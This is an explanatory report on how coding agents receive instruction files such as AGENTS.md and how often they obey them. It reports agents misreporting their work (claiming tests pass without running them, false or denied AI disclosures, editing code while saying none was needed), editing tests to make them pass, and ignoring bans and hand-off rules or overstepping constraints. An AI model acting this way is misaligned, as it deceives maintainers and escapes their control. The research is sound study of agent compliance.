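# Why coding agents obey some standing instructions and neglect others

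## What standing instructions are and how they reach a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task finished. Developers give it one-off requests, such as fixing a bug, and standing instructions, which are rules meant to hold for every task in a project or session. Projects usually keep their standing instructions in an instruction file, a plain Markdown document at the top of the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). The file is most often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on the code-hosting site GitHub in November 2026, about 70 times the number in August 2025.

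Agents follow some of these rules nearly every time and others almost never. A rule that never entered the model's input cannot affect what it does, so it helps to know what the model receives before looking for the cause in the model itself.

### One run, from request to final message

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that assembles its input and runs its tool calls. A tool is a bounded function, such as a command shell or a file editor. In Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code is a harness and Claude is the model inside it. Codex CLI is OpenAI's counterpart. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) uses "context" for the complete input to a single model call. The harness assembles this context for every call.

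Take a small Python library for handling dates. Its function `parse_date` rejects 29 February even in leap years. The AGENTS.md at the root of the repository holds five rules:

1. Run `make test` before declaring a task done.
2. Start every commit message with a type, such as `fix:`.
3. State in the pull-request description that an AI agent wrote the change.
4. Never edit an existing test to make it pass; report the failure instead.
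5. Ask a maintainer before adding a dependency.

(A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message attached. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes, which the project's maintainers review. A dependency is an outside package on which the project relies.)

A developer asks a coding agent to fix the leap-day bug and open a pull request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that follows in Codex CLI, and Claude Code works in much the same way. The harness sends the model general operating instructions, the list of tools, the five rules, and the request. The model can reply with a tool call or a final message. Here it calls a tool to search for `parse_date`. The harness runs the search, appends the call and its output to the input, and queries the model again. Through further calls, the model opens the source file, where a table gives February 28 days,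 and corrects the code for leap years. Each new input begins with the whole of the previous one, so the five rules stay in the same place while code and command output accumulate after them.

If the model then calls `make test`, one old test fails because it asserts that 29 February is always invalid. Editing that test would make the whole suite pass but break rule 4. The model could also replace the home-made parser with an outside date package, but rule 5 requires it to ask a person first. Eventually the model commits its changes, opens the pull request and writes a message with no tool call, perhaps "Fixed leap-day parsing; all tests pass."

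In Bolin's account, the run ends when the model stops calling tools and sends the user a message, whatever the state of the code. Anthropic similarly notes in its glossary that the agent alone decides when it is finished, unless the developer supplies a check it can run.

A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, outputs and edits. Claude Code stores one for each session as a file on the developer's machine and calls it a "transcript". Trajectories are the best evidence available for studying adherence. An agent can write "all tests pass" without ever running `make test`, and the trajectory shows whether it ran the command.

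### How the file enters the model's input

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex CLI looks for instruction files when it starts. It first checks the developer's configuration folder for personal rules, then each folder from the project root down to the one where work begins, taking at most one file from each. If a folder contains both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, Codex uses only the former. It joins the texts in the order it found them, so the rules closest to the work come last, and OpenAI's stated convention is that later guidance overrides earlier guidance. By default, Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, so in a large project with many nested files, the most specific rules are most at risk of being left out.

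The joined text travels in a message with the role "user". Every item in the initial input carries a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have; Bolin lists the roles in descending order as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex places its items in this sequence:

- a developer message about file permissions and network access
- an optional developer message from the person's own settings
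- the user message with the instruction files
- a user message naming the working folder and the shell
- the request itself

The five rules therefore have the same role as the request to fix the bug and come shortly before it. The labels don't give a project's rule priority over what the developer has just typed.

Claude Code similarly loads the CLAUDE.md in the working folder and in every folder above it, along with any personal or organisation-wide file, and orders them from the broadest scope to the most specific. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only once the agent reads or edits something there. When a long session nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, then rereads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk. An instruction that the developer gave only in conversation may be lost.

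Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md until 18 September, when Anthropic (2026) added support for projects that have no CLAUDE.md. Five days later, Anthropic extended this support to sessions running through other cloud providers. Experiments with Claude Code before 18 September needed a CLAUDE.md, a link or an import to carry the rules. A private CLAUDE.local.md counts as a CLAUDE.md, so a developer who adds one for personal notes stops Claude Code from loading the project's shared AGENTS.md, unless they change a setting. A CLAUDE.md containing the line `@AGENTS.md` imports the whole text, but if it only tells the agent in ordinary words to read AGENTS.md, the model decides whether to open it.

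Claude Code puts the text of CLAUDE.md in the conversation, after the system prompt, which is the block of general instructions that the harness sends first. Tags around the text mark it as a reminder from the harness. On most models this reminder is part of a user message, but Anthropic notes that on some it is a separate message with the system role. Two Claude models may therefore receive the same file with different levels of authority, so anyone comparing how well they obey it would want to check which role each one uses.

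The harness also adds its own text around the file. A chapter titled *CLAUDE.md*, in an unofficial book on Claude Code's source code, quotes a preamble that includes the sentence "Be sure to adhere to these instructions" and describes the user's rules as overriding the model's default behaviour. (The chapter places this preamble in the system prompt, which does not match Anthropic's current account.) The wording is forceful, but no mechanism enforces it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides. Sharma makes the more general point that nothing in the agent checks whether it followed the rules.

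Many documents that human contributors treat as binding are not loaded automatically. Neither harness looks by default for CONTRIBUTING.md, where open-source projects traditionally explain how to submit work, or for a pull-request template. Codex loads such a file only if the developer adds its name as a fallback, and Claude Code only through an import. The agent can still open these files with its tools, but the text then appears mid-run as the output of a command. If the maintainers of the date library had written rule 3 only in their pull-request template, the agent could have opened its pull request without ever seeing the rule.

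Other harnesses use their own filenames. Galster and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot reads copilot-instructions.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, though Copilot also accepts the other tools' files, and AGENTS.md is emerging as the common format.

### What real files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports an October 2026 census of 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root, as did 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Where a project had both files, one usually just pointed to the other, so Zarzycki treated each project's files as a single set of instructions.

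The median set has 818 words. A tenth of sets have fewer than about 160 words, and a tenth have more than about 3,000. At six or seven characters a word, 3,000 words take up about 20 KB, which is still under Codex's default limit. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and the rest are references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. Zarzycki extracted 341,852 statements from about 6,000 sets, or about 57 per set, which suggests roughly thirty rules in an average project. This estimate is rough, and long files raise it, but five rules is clearly few by comparison.

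Rules about the code itself appear in 88.7% of projects, rules about workflow in 85.4%, rules about the agent's own conduct in 79.3%, and rules about the instruction files in 52.7%. The most common specific subject is verifying work before declaring it done, as in rule 1, which 49.7% of projects cover. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require a structured header like the one in rule 2. Only 4.9% of files with rules on writing tests explicitly forbid weakening a test to make it pass, as rule 4 does.

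Projects disagree on rule 3. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. For pull-request descriptions, more files require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). No single habit learned in training could satisfy all of these projects, so an agent has to rely on each project's file.

Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives (statements with some binding force, from obligations to permissions) give no reason, and that prohibitions average 15.8% of a project's directives. Only 3.5% of directives are vague, so vagueness is unlikely to explain much of the neglect.

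Language models classified the statements behind these figures, and their labels matched each other far better than they matched a person's. When Zarzycki coded a sample of 60 statements by hand, the models' labels matched the hand labels 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43–50% of the time on its broad subject area. The share of rules is therefore more reliable than any ranking of topics.

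### Sorting the five rules

The five rules are in one short file, and the harness delivers them in the same message, but they require different things of an agent that is trying to finish a bug fix.

| Rule | Adds or forbids | Cost of keeping it | Effect on fixing the bug | Where a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | Adds a step | One command, then any repairs | Helps, if the tests catch a fault | Trajectory |
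| 2. `fix:` prefix | Adds a detail | A few characters | None | Commit |
| 3. Disclose AI use | Adds a sentence | One sentence | None | Pull request |
| 4. Leave old tests alone | Forbids an edit | Possibly an unfinished task | Can block a passing result | Changes to the test files |
| 5. Ask about dependencies | Forbids a step until a person agrees | A halt and a wait | Delays it | Dependency list and trajectory |

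Rules 1 to 3 are additive instructions, which add something to what the agent would have done anyway. Rules 4 and 5 are restraint instructions, which require it to stop or to leave a step to a person. In this small file the restraint instructions are also the more burdensome ones, but an additive instruction can be burdensome too, such as running a test suite that takes an hour, and a restraint instruction such as leaving one folder untouched usually isn't.

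Whether a rule helps the task depends on who judges success. If success means that every test passes, rule 4 gets in the way, because the quickest way to make them all pass is to edit the mistaken test. A maintainer who wants to know that the old test was wrong would consider a run successful if it ended with one failing test and an honest report. Rules 2 and 3 don't affect how `parse_date` behaves under either standard.

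The last column limits what researchers can learn from public repositories, where they see commits and pull requests but seldom trajectories. They can see a commit's `fix:` prefix, but not whether the tests ran before the commit. A disclosure may also come from the harness rather than from rule 3, because Claude Code supplies attribution lines for commits and pull requests by default. Compliance with rule 5 is even harder to judge. If the agent fixes the leap-day table by hand and never considers an outside package, the dependency list stays the same, but that isn't evidence that the agent would have asked about one.

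## How often agents follow each instruction

Suppose the agent working on the date library makes ten commits and starts eight of its commit messages with a type, as rule 2 requires. Its compliance rate is 80%, because it kept the rule in eight of ten applicable cases. An applicable case is a run or commit in which the agent could have kept or broken the rule. A commit that only corrects a typo is not an applicable case for rule 5, which covers new dependencies.

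Averaging compliance rates over a whole file can hide large differences between rules. An agent that follows every rule 60% of the time has the same average as one that always follows 60% of the rules and never follows the rest, but a maintainer would deal with them differently. The largest study of real commits found something close to the second case.

### From 14,902 instructions to 2,053

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched each commit an agent made on GitHub with the version of the instruction file in force at the time, so that agents weren't judged against rules added later. Their data cover 268 repositories, three agents (GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex), 6,541 commits and 621 snapshots, each a distinct version of an instruction file.

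A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots. About one in seven ended up with a compliance rate.

| Requirement at each step | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a snapshot | 14,902 | 100% |
| States the rule directly | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Describes a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Leaves evidence that a script could check | 6,552 | 44.0% |
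| Has an acceptable checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Has at least one applicable commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The demand for checkable evidence removes rules that leave no trace in a commit. Voria and colleagues give the example "run the linter" (a linter is a program that flags suspicious or badly formatted code), and rule 1 of the date library is another. This step cut the direct, concrete rules on building and running software by three-quarters, from 767 to 189, but cut those on implementation details by only an eighth. Commits therefore provide little evidence of whether agents follow the verification rules that Zarzycki found in half of all projects.

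*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that, in controlled runs, compliance with a verification rule ranged from 4% to 92% across four agents, while compliance with rules demanding restraint was 0%.

The 44.0% figure is probably too high. One of the researchers checked 84 snapshots by hand, and only 27.7% of the genuine instructions in them met all three criteria. The model had classified too many rules as checkable.

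For each remaining rule, a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote ten candidate scripts and ten tests for them. Each test consists of two invented commits, one that keeps the rule and one that breaks it. For rule 2, a test might pair the message "fix: accept 29 February" with "accept 29 February". Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it passed at least two tests and at least one other script agreed with it on 60% or more of the tests passed. They had wanted exact agreement, but it almost never occurred in a pilot.

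The invented commits also determined where a rule applied. If a rule's invented commits contained only Python files, the rule counted as applicable to any commit that touched a Python file. Half of the accepted scripts had no suitable commit to check. The filter is crude, but omitting it would have been worse, because 62.3% of the accepted scripts return "kept" for a commit with no relevant files.

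### Two peaks

The 2,053 rules had 18,594 applicable cases in total. The compliance rate averaged 59.8% across rules, but few individual rules had a rate near that average. Agents followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every applicable commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and the remaining 171 (8.3%) in some but not all.

Small samples explain some of this clustering at 0% and 100%. The median rule had three applicable commits, and 540 rules had just one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only the 1,144 rules with at least three applicable commits, 87.3% were still at one extreme or the other, as were 86.2% of the 819 rules with at least five. Chance would produce far fewer extreme rates. If agents followed every rule 60% of the time, independently from commit to commit, about 9% of rules with five applicable commits would be at 0% or 100% (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), and the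 share would be smaller for rules with more commits.

However, commits in the same repository are not independent. Agents return to the same files, and the scripts check the whole file after each commit without identifying which lines changed. A badly named function that a person wrote years ago could therefore be counted as the agent's violation every time the agent edited that file.

A bigger worry is that some scripts misstate the rules they check. A researcher compared 94 accepted scripts with their rules and judged 67 (71.3%) faithful. The most common fault was to treat an example as a requirement. A script for rule 2 with this fault would accept `fix:` and reject `docs:`, although the rule allows any type. Scripts that are too strict in this way report too many breaches and permissive ones report too few, and Voria and colleagues could not tell which error has the larger effect. Both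 kinds of faulty script tend to repeat the same mistake across commits, which adds to the peaks.

The two peaks look real even after allowing for faulty scripts. If 28.7% of the scripts for the 819 rules with at least five commits were faulty, and every faulty script gave a rate of 0% or 100%, about 81% of the other scripts would still give one of those two rates. But the heights of the peaks are uncertain, and 37.3% is a shaky estimate of how many rules agents ignore.

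The upper peak is also hard to interpret because Voria and colleagues never observed what the agents would have done without the rules. A project that requires four-space indentation in Python will probably get it from any current model, with or without an instruction file. Settling this would require measuring each rule's lift, which is the compliance rate with the instruction present minus the rate of the same behaviour without it. A rule with 100% compliance may have a lift of zero. The lower peak is more informative, as far as the scripts are right, because a rule with 0% compliance cannot have a positive lift.

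### Differences by subject and by agent

Compliance differs only somewhat between the categories in Voria and colleagues, so a rule's subject does not seem to decide which peak it belongs to. Rules on implementation details, such as naming conventions, had a mean compliance rate of 63.6% over 1,022 rules, and rules on testing had 49.2% over 270. This is the only difference between categories that holds at both stricter thresholds, three commits and five. The difference is small. In random pairs of one rule from each category, the share where the implementation rule has the higher rate is only 15 percentage points larger than the share where it has the lower one. An order to run the tests leaves no evidence in a commit, so the testing rules measured here should mostly concern how agents write tests, and their lower rate is not evidence that agents skip the test suite.

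Rules on the development process, such as branching and commit formats, had the lowest mean among the categories with a reasonable number of rules, at 34.0% over 50 rules. In the full sample they scored significantly below three other categories, but none of those differences remains significant in the sensitivity check. Their mean falls to 25.0% over the 14 rules left at the first threshold and 21.4% over the seven left at the second, so the gap hasn't closed, but seven rules are too few to establish it.

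Copilot's commits complied with their instruction files more often (66.0%) than those of Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). Only the gap between Copilot and Claude Code holds up at every threshold. Even that gap may be due more to the files than to the agents, because the comparison doesn't account for differences in the instructions that projects give each agent.

### Keeping every rule in the same run

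*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often agents follow single rules and how often they get through a whole task without a breach. Its benchmark, OctoBench, has 217 tasks in 34 packaged coding environments and uses three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). The rules come from the system prompt, the user's request, instruction files, tool descriptions, reminders that the harness inserts, "skills" (written procedures for a particular kind of job) and "memory" (notes saved from earlier work).

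Ding and colleagues built a checklist for each task by first having an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt the task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then turned the trajectories into yes-or-no items and merged them into one list, and people reviewed the results. The checklists contain 7,098 items, or 32.7 per task on average. About four-fifths of the items check formats, styles and policies, and most of the others check the coding work itself.

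Three judge models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) went through every new trajectory item by item. An item drops out if the situation it covers never arose. Write Kᵢ for the number of items that remain in task i, and rᵢₖ for the verdict on item k, which is 1 if the agent kept it and 0 if not. Over N tasks, the two scores are:

- item-level success = (1/N) Σᵢ (Σₖ rᵢₖ / Kᵢ)
- all-or-nothing success = (1/N) Σᵢ (Πₖ rᵢₖ)

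The product in the second formula is 1 only if every verdict is 1, so a single breach costs the agent the whole task.

Eight models from 2025 had item-level scores between 79.8% and 85.6% and all-or-nothing scores between 9.7% and 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both.

The second set of scores is surprisingly high given the first, although Ding and colleagues stress how low it is. Opus 4.5 completed 28.1% of its runs without a breach. If it had an 85.6% chance of following each of 33 items, independently of the others, it would have done so in only about 0.6% of runs (0.856³³). Some items are not triggered in a given task, but it is implausible that this explains the whole gap. Independence would give 28% only if about eight items applied per task, and 16 items would give 8%.

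The failures must therefore cluster, with many in some runs and none in others. If all 33 items count, the runs that weren't perfect must have had between six and seven breaches each on average. MiniMax's *OctoCodingBench* (2026), the public release of the benchmark, shows the same thing at a higher level. There Opus 4.5 has 91.2% of items and 36.2% of whole tasks, where independence over 33 items would predict about 5%. (MiniMax is an AI company that helped to build the benchmark, and its own M2.1 model is second on the list.)

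Failures could cluster within a run, since an agent that misses or loses track of a document might break all the rules in it. Differences between tasks could produce the same scores. For example, an agent that followed 99.8% of items in three tasks out of ten and 79.6% in the other seven, with every item independent of the rest, would have an item-level score of 85.7% and an all-or-nothing score of 28%, almost exactly what Opus 4.5 achieved. Hard rules could create this difference if they occur in some tasks and not in others. If they were spread evenly over all tasks, they would instead lower the all-or-nothing score, because for a given average a product of unequal probabilities is smaller than a product of equal ones. Repeated runs of the same task could distinguish the two explanations. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times per model, but they don't report how scores varied between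 runs of the same task.

The all-or-nothing score is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judges. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of items would fail more than a quarter of perfect runs on a 33-item checklist. Opus 4.5's score ranged from 25.9% to 31.3% across the three judges, though no model's rank differed by more than one place between judges.

Scores also varied with the source of the rule. These are the results for Opus 4.5 in two of the harnesses:

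| Source of the rule | Kilo: items | Kilo: all-or-nothing | Droid: items | Droid: all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 98.8% | 91.7% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Memory | 98.8% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Harness reminders | 95.8% | 86.9% | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| Tool descriptions | 93.6% | 54.2% | 94.2% | 62.7% |
| System prompt | 91.0% | 37.1% | 97.2% | 67.1% |
| User's request | 85.6% | 70.1% | 97.6% | 85.5% |

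Agents follow AGENTS.md very well here, much better than they followed the real instruction files in Voria and colleagues. The choice of rules may explain much of that. For instruction files, the benchmark uses rules that can be checked with a clear yes or no, such as those on naming, import order and formatting. For system prompts, it uses rules that agents were known to break and pairs them with requests that put pressure on the agent to break them. The table therefore can't show that agents would follow a rule more often if it moved from the system prompt to AGENTS.md. The results for these two harnesses don't include skills, which were the weak spot in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 followed all the skill items in 58.5% of cases there, and MiniMax M2.1 in 12.3%.

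Ding and colleagues also took runs in which a model had failed some checks, told it which ones, and let it try again. All four models they tested improved. ChatGLM-4.6's all-or-nothing score rose from 21.4% to 38.2%, and Opus 4.5's from 38.4% to 45.6%. So the models could have avoided some of the original breaches. But more than half of each model's second attempts still contained at least one breach.

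### Scores for newer models

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most released in 2026, on 60 multi-turn coding tasks. Each task has 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 can be judged. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the applicable rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. These results look similar to OctoBench's item-level scores, but the two benchmarks use different rules and judges, so comparing them doesn't show whether models have improved.

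Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models without the rule to learn what agents do by default. Where those runs didn't show a clear default, they relied on earlier labels. All twelve models did worse on rules that oppose the default. Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% on those rules, which make up about half of all verdicts, so its overall score implies that it followed roughly 94% of the others. Much of what looks like obedience in an overall score may be behaviour that the agent would have shown without the rule.

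The models also tended to break the same rules. Across 242 rules, each model's pass rates correlated with the whole group's mean at 0.80 on average. Breaches must therefore be due partly to the rule itself or to something the models' training has in common. The broad type of rule again explains only a little of the variation, with pass rates ranging from 70.9% for rules controlling the agent's output to 82.6% for numerical limits.

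The study's main weakness is that a language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues swapped the judge on a sample of 116 verdicts, the two judges agreed on 62.1%, only a little better than chance. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge. The penalty for opposing a default is better supported, because it appears for all twelve models in the verdicts that programs decided alone, and is larger there.

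### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied breaches through developers' reactions to them. They analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 and drawn from 1,639 repositories. GPT-5.4 searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed episodes that the text did not support, leaving 16,118. Human annotators judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

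The most common complaint was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint, which happened in 38.3% of episodes. Agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them. One agent turned a small change to one database column into a full migration. MiniMax (2026) also reports that failure to follow explicit instructions is the most frequent complaint in its user feedback.

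This 38.3% is a share of complaints, and it can't be compared with a compliance rate because nobody counted the constraints that agents followed. It includes both standing instructions and requests made in passing, and it leaves out breaches that the developer missed or fixed without complaining. For example, rule 3 of the date library requires disclosure of AI use, but an agent's failure to disclose it could easily go unreported.

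Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share of episodes involving constraint violations rose. That share rose in both code editors and command-line tools, so the growing use of command-line agents doesn't explain the increase. The share involving faulty code fell. Because there were fewer episodes per message overall, the number of constraint violations per message may have risen or fallen, and Tang and colleagues don't say which.

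The same caution applies to comparing the two kinds of tool. Constraint violations made up 49.5% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32.3% in editor sessions, but editor sessions had far more episodes per user message (0.132 against 0.051). Multiplying each share by its episode rate gives roughly 0.04 violations per message in editors and 0.025 on the command line, even though a single message to a command-line agent probably starts more work.

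Tang and colleagues attributed 73.7% of the violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They used this label when no more specific cause fitted, so it doesn't explain why the agent broke that instruction but followed others.

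## Instructions to add a step and instructions to stop

If the maintainers of the date library replaced rule 3, which requires disclosure of AI use, with a ban on AI-written code, an agent could no longer comply by adding a sentence to its pull request. It would have to give up the pull request. Open-source projects have adopted both kinds of rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (July 2026), Wenhao Yang, Runzhi He and Minghui Zhou found that agents often follow instructions to add a step, at least after a correction, but hardly ever follow instructions to stop.

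### RepoComplianceBench

Yang, He and Zhou gathered the AI policies of 102 open-source communities, divided them into 455 provisions and tested four types of rule:

- Refusal rules ban AI-generated contributions.
- Disclosure rules require contributors to declare AI assistance.
- Verification rules require certain checks before submission.
- Hand-off rules reserve a step for a person, such as opening the pull request.

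Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, pairs these rules with 106 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 49 repositories. All the issues are simple and self-contained, and each project had published its rule before anyone fixed the issue. The researchers rebuilt each repository as it stood before the fix and left out the later history so that the agent couldn't look up the answer. The agent had to produce commits and a pull-request description, which stood in for a real submission.

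The researchers tested the agent under four conditions. In the unaided condition, the agent received the repository as its maintainers had left it. In the reminder condition, AGENTS.md also contained one sentence requiring AI-assisted contributions to comply with the repository's AI policy. In the quotation condition, AGENTS.md contained the rule itself. In the feedback condition, the researchers took unaided runs in which the agent had broken the rule and sent it one message in the same session, naming the clause and asking for a correction.

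A program checked the directly observable facts, and a language model judged the rest from the trajectory. An agent passed the verification rule if it ran any of the required checks, even if the check failed. It passed the disclosure rule only if it named its true vendor, and the refusal rule only if it declined and gave the policy as its reason. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no contribution in 19 runs under a ban, but none counted as refusals, because the trajectories showed only unsolved or abandoned tasks.

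OpenCode ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex ran both GPT models, and Claude Code ran Sonnet 4.6. These are the compliant runs out of all valid runs:

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Unaided | 7/30 (23%) | 5/30 (17%) | 12/30 (40%) | 11/30 (37%) |
| Disclose | Reminder | 4/29 (14%) | 9/29 (31%) | 18/30 (60%) | 11/30 (37%) |
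| Disclose | Quotation | 6/30 (20%) | 18/30 (60%) | 23/30 (77%) | 23/30 (77%) |
| Verify | Unaided | 14/26 (54%) | 1/25 (4%) | 23/25 (92%) | 11/26 (42%) |
| Verify | Reminder | 12/25 (48%) | 2/25 (8%) | 21/25 (84%) | 12/26 (46%) |
| Verify | Quotation | 12/26 (46%) | 2/26 (8%) | 23/25 (92%) | 11/26 (42%) |
| Refuse | Unaided | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Refuse | Reminder | 0/28 | 0/29 | 1/30 (3%) | 0/30 |
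| Refuse | Quotation | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 (10%) | 0/30 |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |

Hand-off has no usable results for reminders or quotation, probably because nearly all the hand-off rules were in the agents' input from the start. Each agent made 280 runs, which is 106 unaided runs plus two more for each of the 87 issues whose rule was not already in a file that the harness loads. The other three types of rule account for at least 86 of those 87 issues, which leaves at most one for hand-off.

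### Finding the rule

Where the harness did not load the rule automatically, agents opened the file containing it in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). Of the 248 violations, 242 came in runs that never opened the file. The unaided rates for disclosure and verification therefore mostly reflect what agents do without having read the rule. In the same harness, and usually without having seen the rule, GPT-5.5 nearly always ran the required checks while GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever did.

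Agents often don't look for a project's policy documents even when told where they are. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested four models on 500 tasks from 12 repositories. They gave the agents the location of each project's policy documents and told them to look there before starting. Agents tried to fetch a document in 28.9% of runs and obtained policy text in 12.6%.

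### Putting the rule in front of the agent

Quotation raised disclosure rates for three of the four agents. Sonnet 4.6 went from 37% to 77%, GPT-5.5 from 40% to 77%, and GPT-5.3-Codex from 17% to 60%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at about a fifth. The general reminder helped only the two GPT models. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes added a false disclosure, signing their work as Claude. In other runs, the agent ticked a box in the pull-request template declaring that no AI had been involved.

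Quotation barely improved verification. GPT-5.3-Codex went from one compliant run to two, and no other agent improved. Yang, He and Zhou acknowledge this in their results, but in their abstract they list reminders and quotation as improving verification, and in their introduction they say that all three interventions raise it to 90–100%, when only feedback did. Disclosure and verification rules both add a step, so the fact that a rule adds a step doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it once it has the text.

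Getting agents to disclose AI use seems harder in the tests by Dang and colleagues. When they supplied each project's rules in a local file, compliance with rules on AI-assisted contributions rose from 15.3% to 26.6% in one harness and from 20.6% to 30.7% in another. These were the lowest rates of the eight categories, and the failures included missing disclosures. Compliance with commit conventions rose from around 60% to around 90%. Both kinds of rule mostly add steps, and neither should interfere with fixing a bug.

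### One message after the run

The feedback condition separates the types of rule much more sharply. Here the counts are the runs that one message repaired, out of the runs that had first broken the rule:

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 13/14 | 27/27 | 2/2 | 16/19 | 58/62 |
| Disclose | 17/23 | 11/25 | 18/19 | 18/19 | 64/86 |
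| Refuse | 4/27 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 7/30 | 13/117 |
| Hand off | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 | 3/37 |

The percentages that Yang, He and Zhou print beside these counts include runs that complied without feedback, so they differ from the share of failures that feedback repaired. For Sonnet 4.6, feedback repaired 18 of 19 disclosure failures, or 95%, while the printed figure is 97% because it adds the 11 runs that needed no repair. The difference is larger for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose printed figure for disclosure is 55% although feedback repaired only 44% of its failures. GPT-5.3-Codex often responded to the feedback message by naming the wrong vendor.

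GPT-5.5 kept its banned contribution in all 30 cases where it was corrected. The abstract's claim that agents never refuse under any condition is still slightly too strong. GPT-5.5 refused four times when AGENTS.md contained a reminder or the ban itself, and the other three agents withdrew 13 contributions after feedback.

### Is undoing work the obstacle?

Yang, He and Zhou argue that agents follow instructions to add a step but neglect instructions to stop because they will extend existing work but not undo it. A test run or a disclosure extends the work, while a withdrawal discards it.

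*SWE-Residual* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports tests in which agents took over a repository containing another agent's failed attempt. The agents tended to accept the earlier work as it stood. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the continuations that failed, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents also neglected to add what was missing. They changed files that their predecessor had wrongly left alone in at most 15.0% of runs, compared with at least 40.5% when they started from a clean repository. If agents were generally ready to extend existing work, we would expect more additions.

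The quotation condition in RepoComplianceBench is a bigger problem for the explanation, because a reluctance to discard finished work can't explain why agents start banned work. The ban was in AGENTS.md before the agent had written anything, so the agent could have refused without undoing any work. Agents refused in 3 of 116 runs, all by GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 never refused beforehand but withdrew 7 of its 30 contributions after feedback. Feedback is a more direct prompt than a line in a file, so the two conditions aren't a clean comparison.

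Agents also delete their own code readily when the request gives them a reason to. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask agents ten times in a row to refactor code, which means tidying its structure without changing what it does. The user never named a target. The code came from 50 short textbook programs and 10 highly graded student projects, all in Java. By standard quality measures, most of the improvement came on the first turn, yet five models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the textbook programs, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 classes and methods per program that it had added in earlier turns. The lowest average was 1.5, for GPT-5.5.

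Jiang and colleagues report that agents sometimes edited code in the same turn in which they wrote that it needed no further change. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns where it made such a statement on the student projects, and in 24.3% on the textbook programs. On the textbook programs, the rate was 36.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and between 4% and 16% for the three GPT models.

These rates are weaker evidence than they appear. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to find the stop claims. The search flagged 430 of the 454 turns without edits, and its precision of 0.72 implies that it also flagged about 167 turns with edits. Jiang and colleagues count those 167 turns as false alarms when they assess the search, but as contradictions when they report their results. Only reading the replies would show which they are. For example, a reply saying that the code is already clean, so the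 agent only renamed one method, could trigger the search without contradicting anything.

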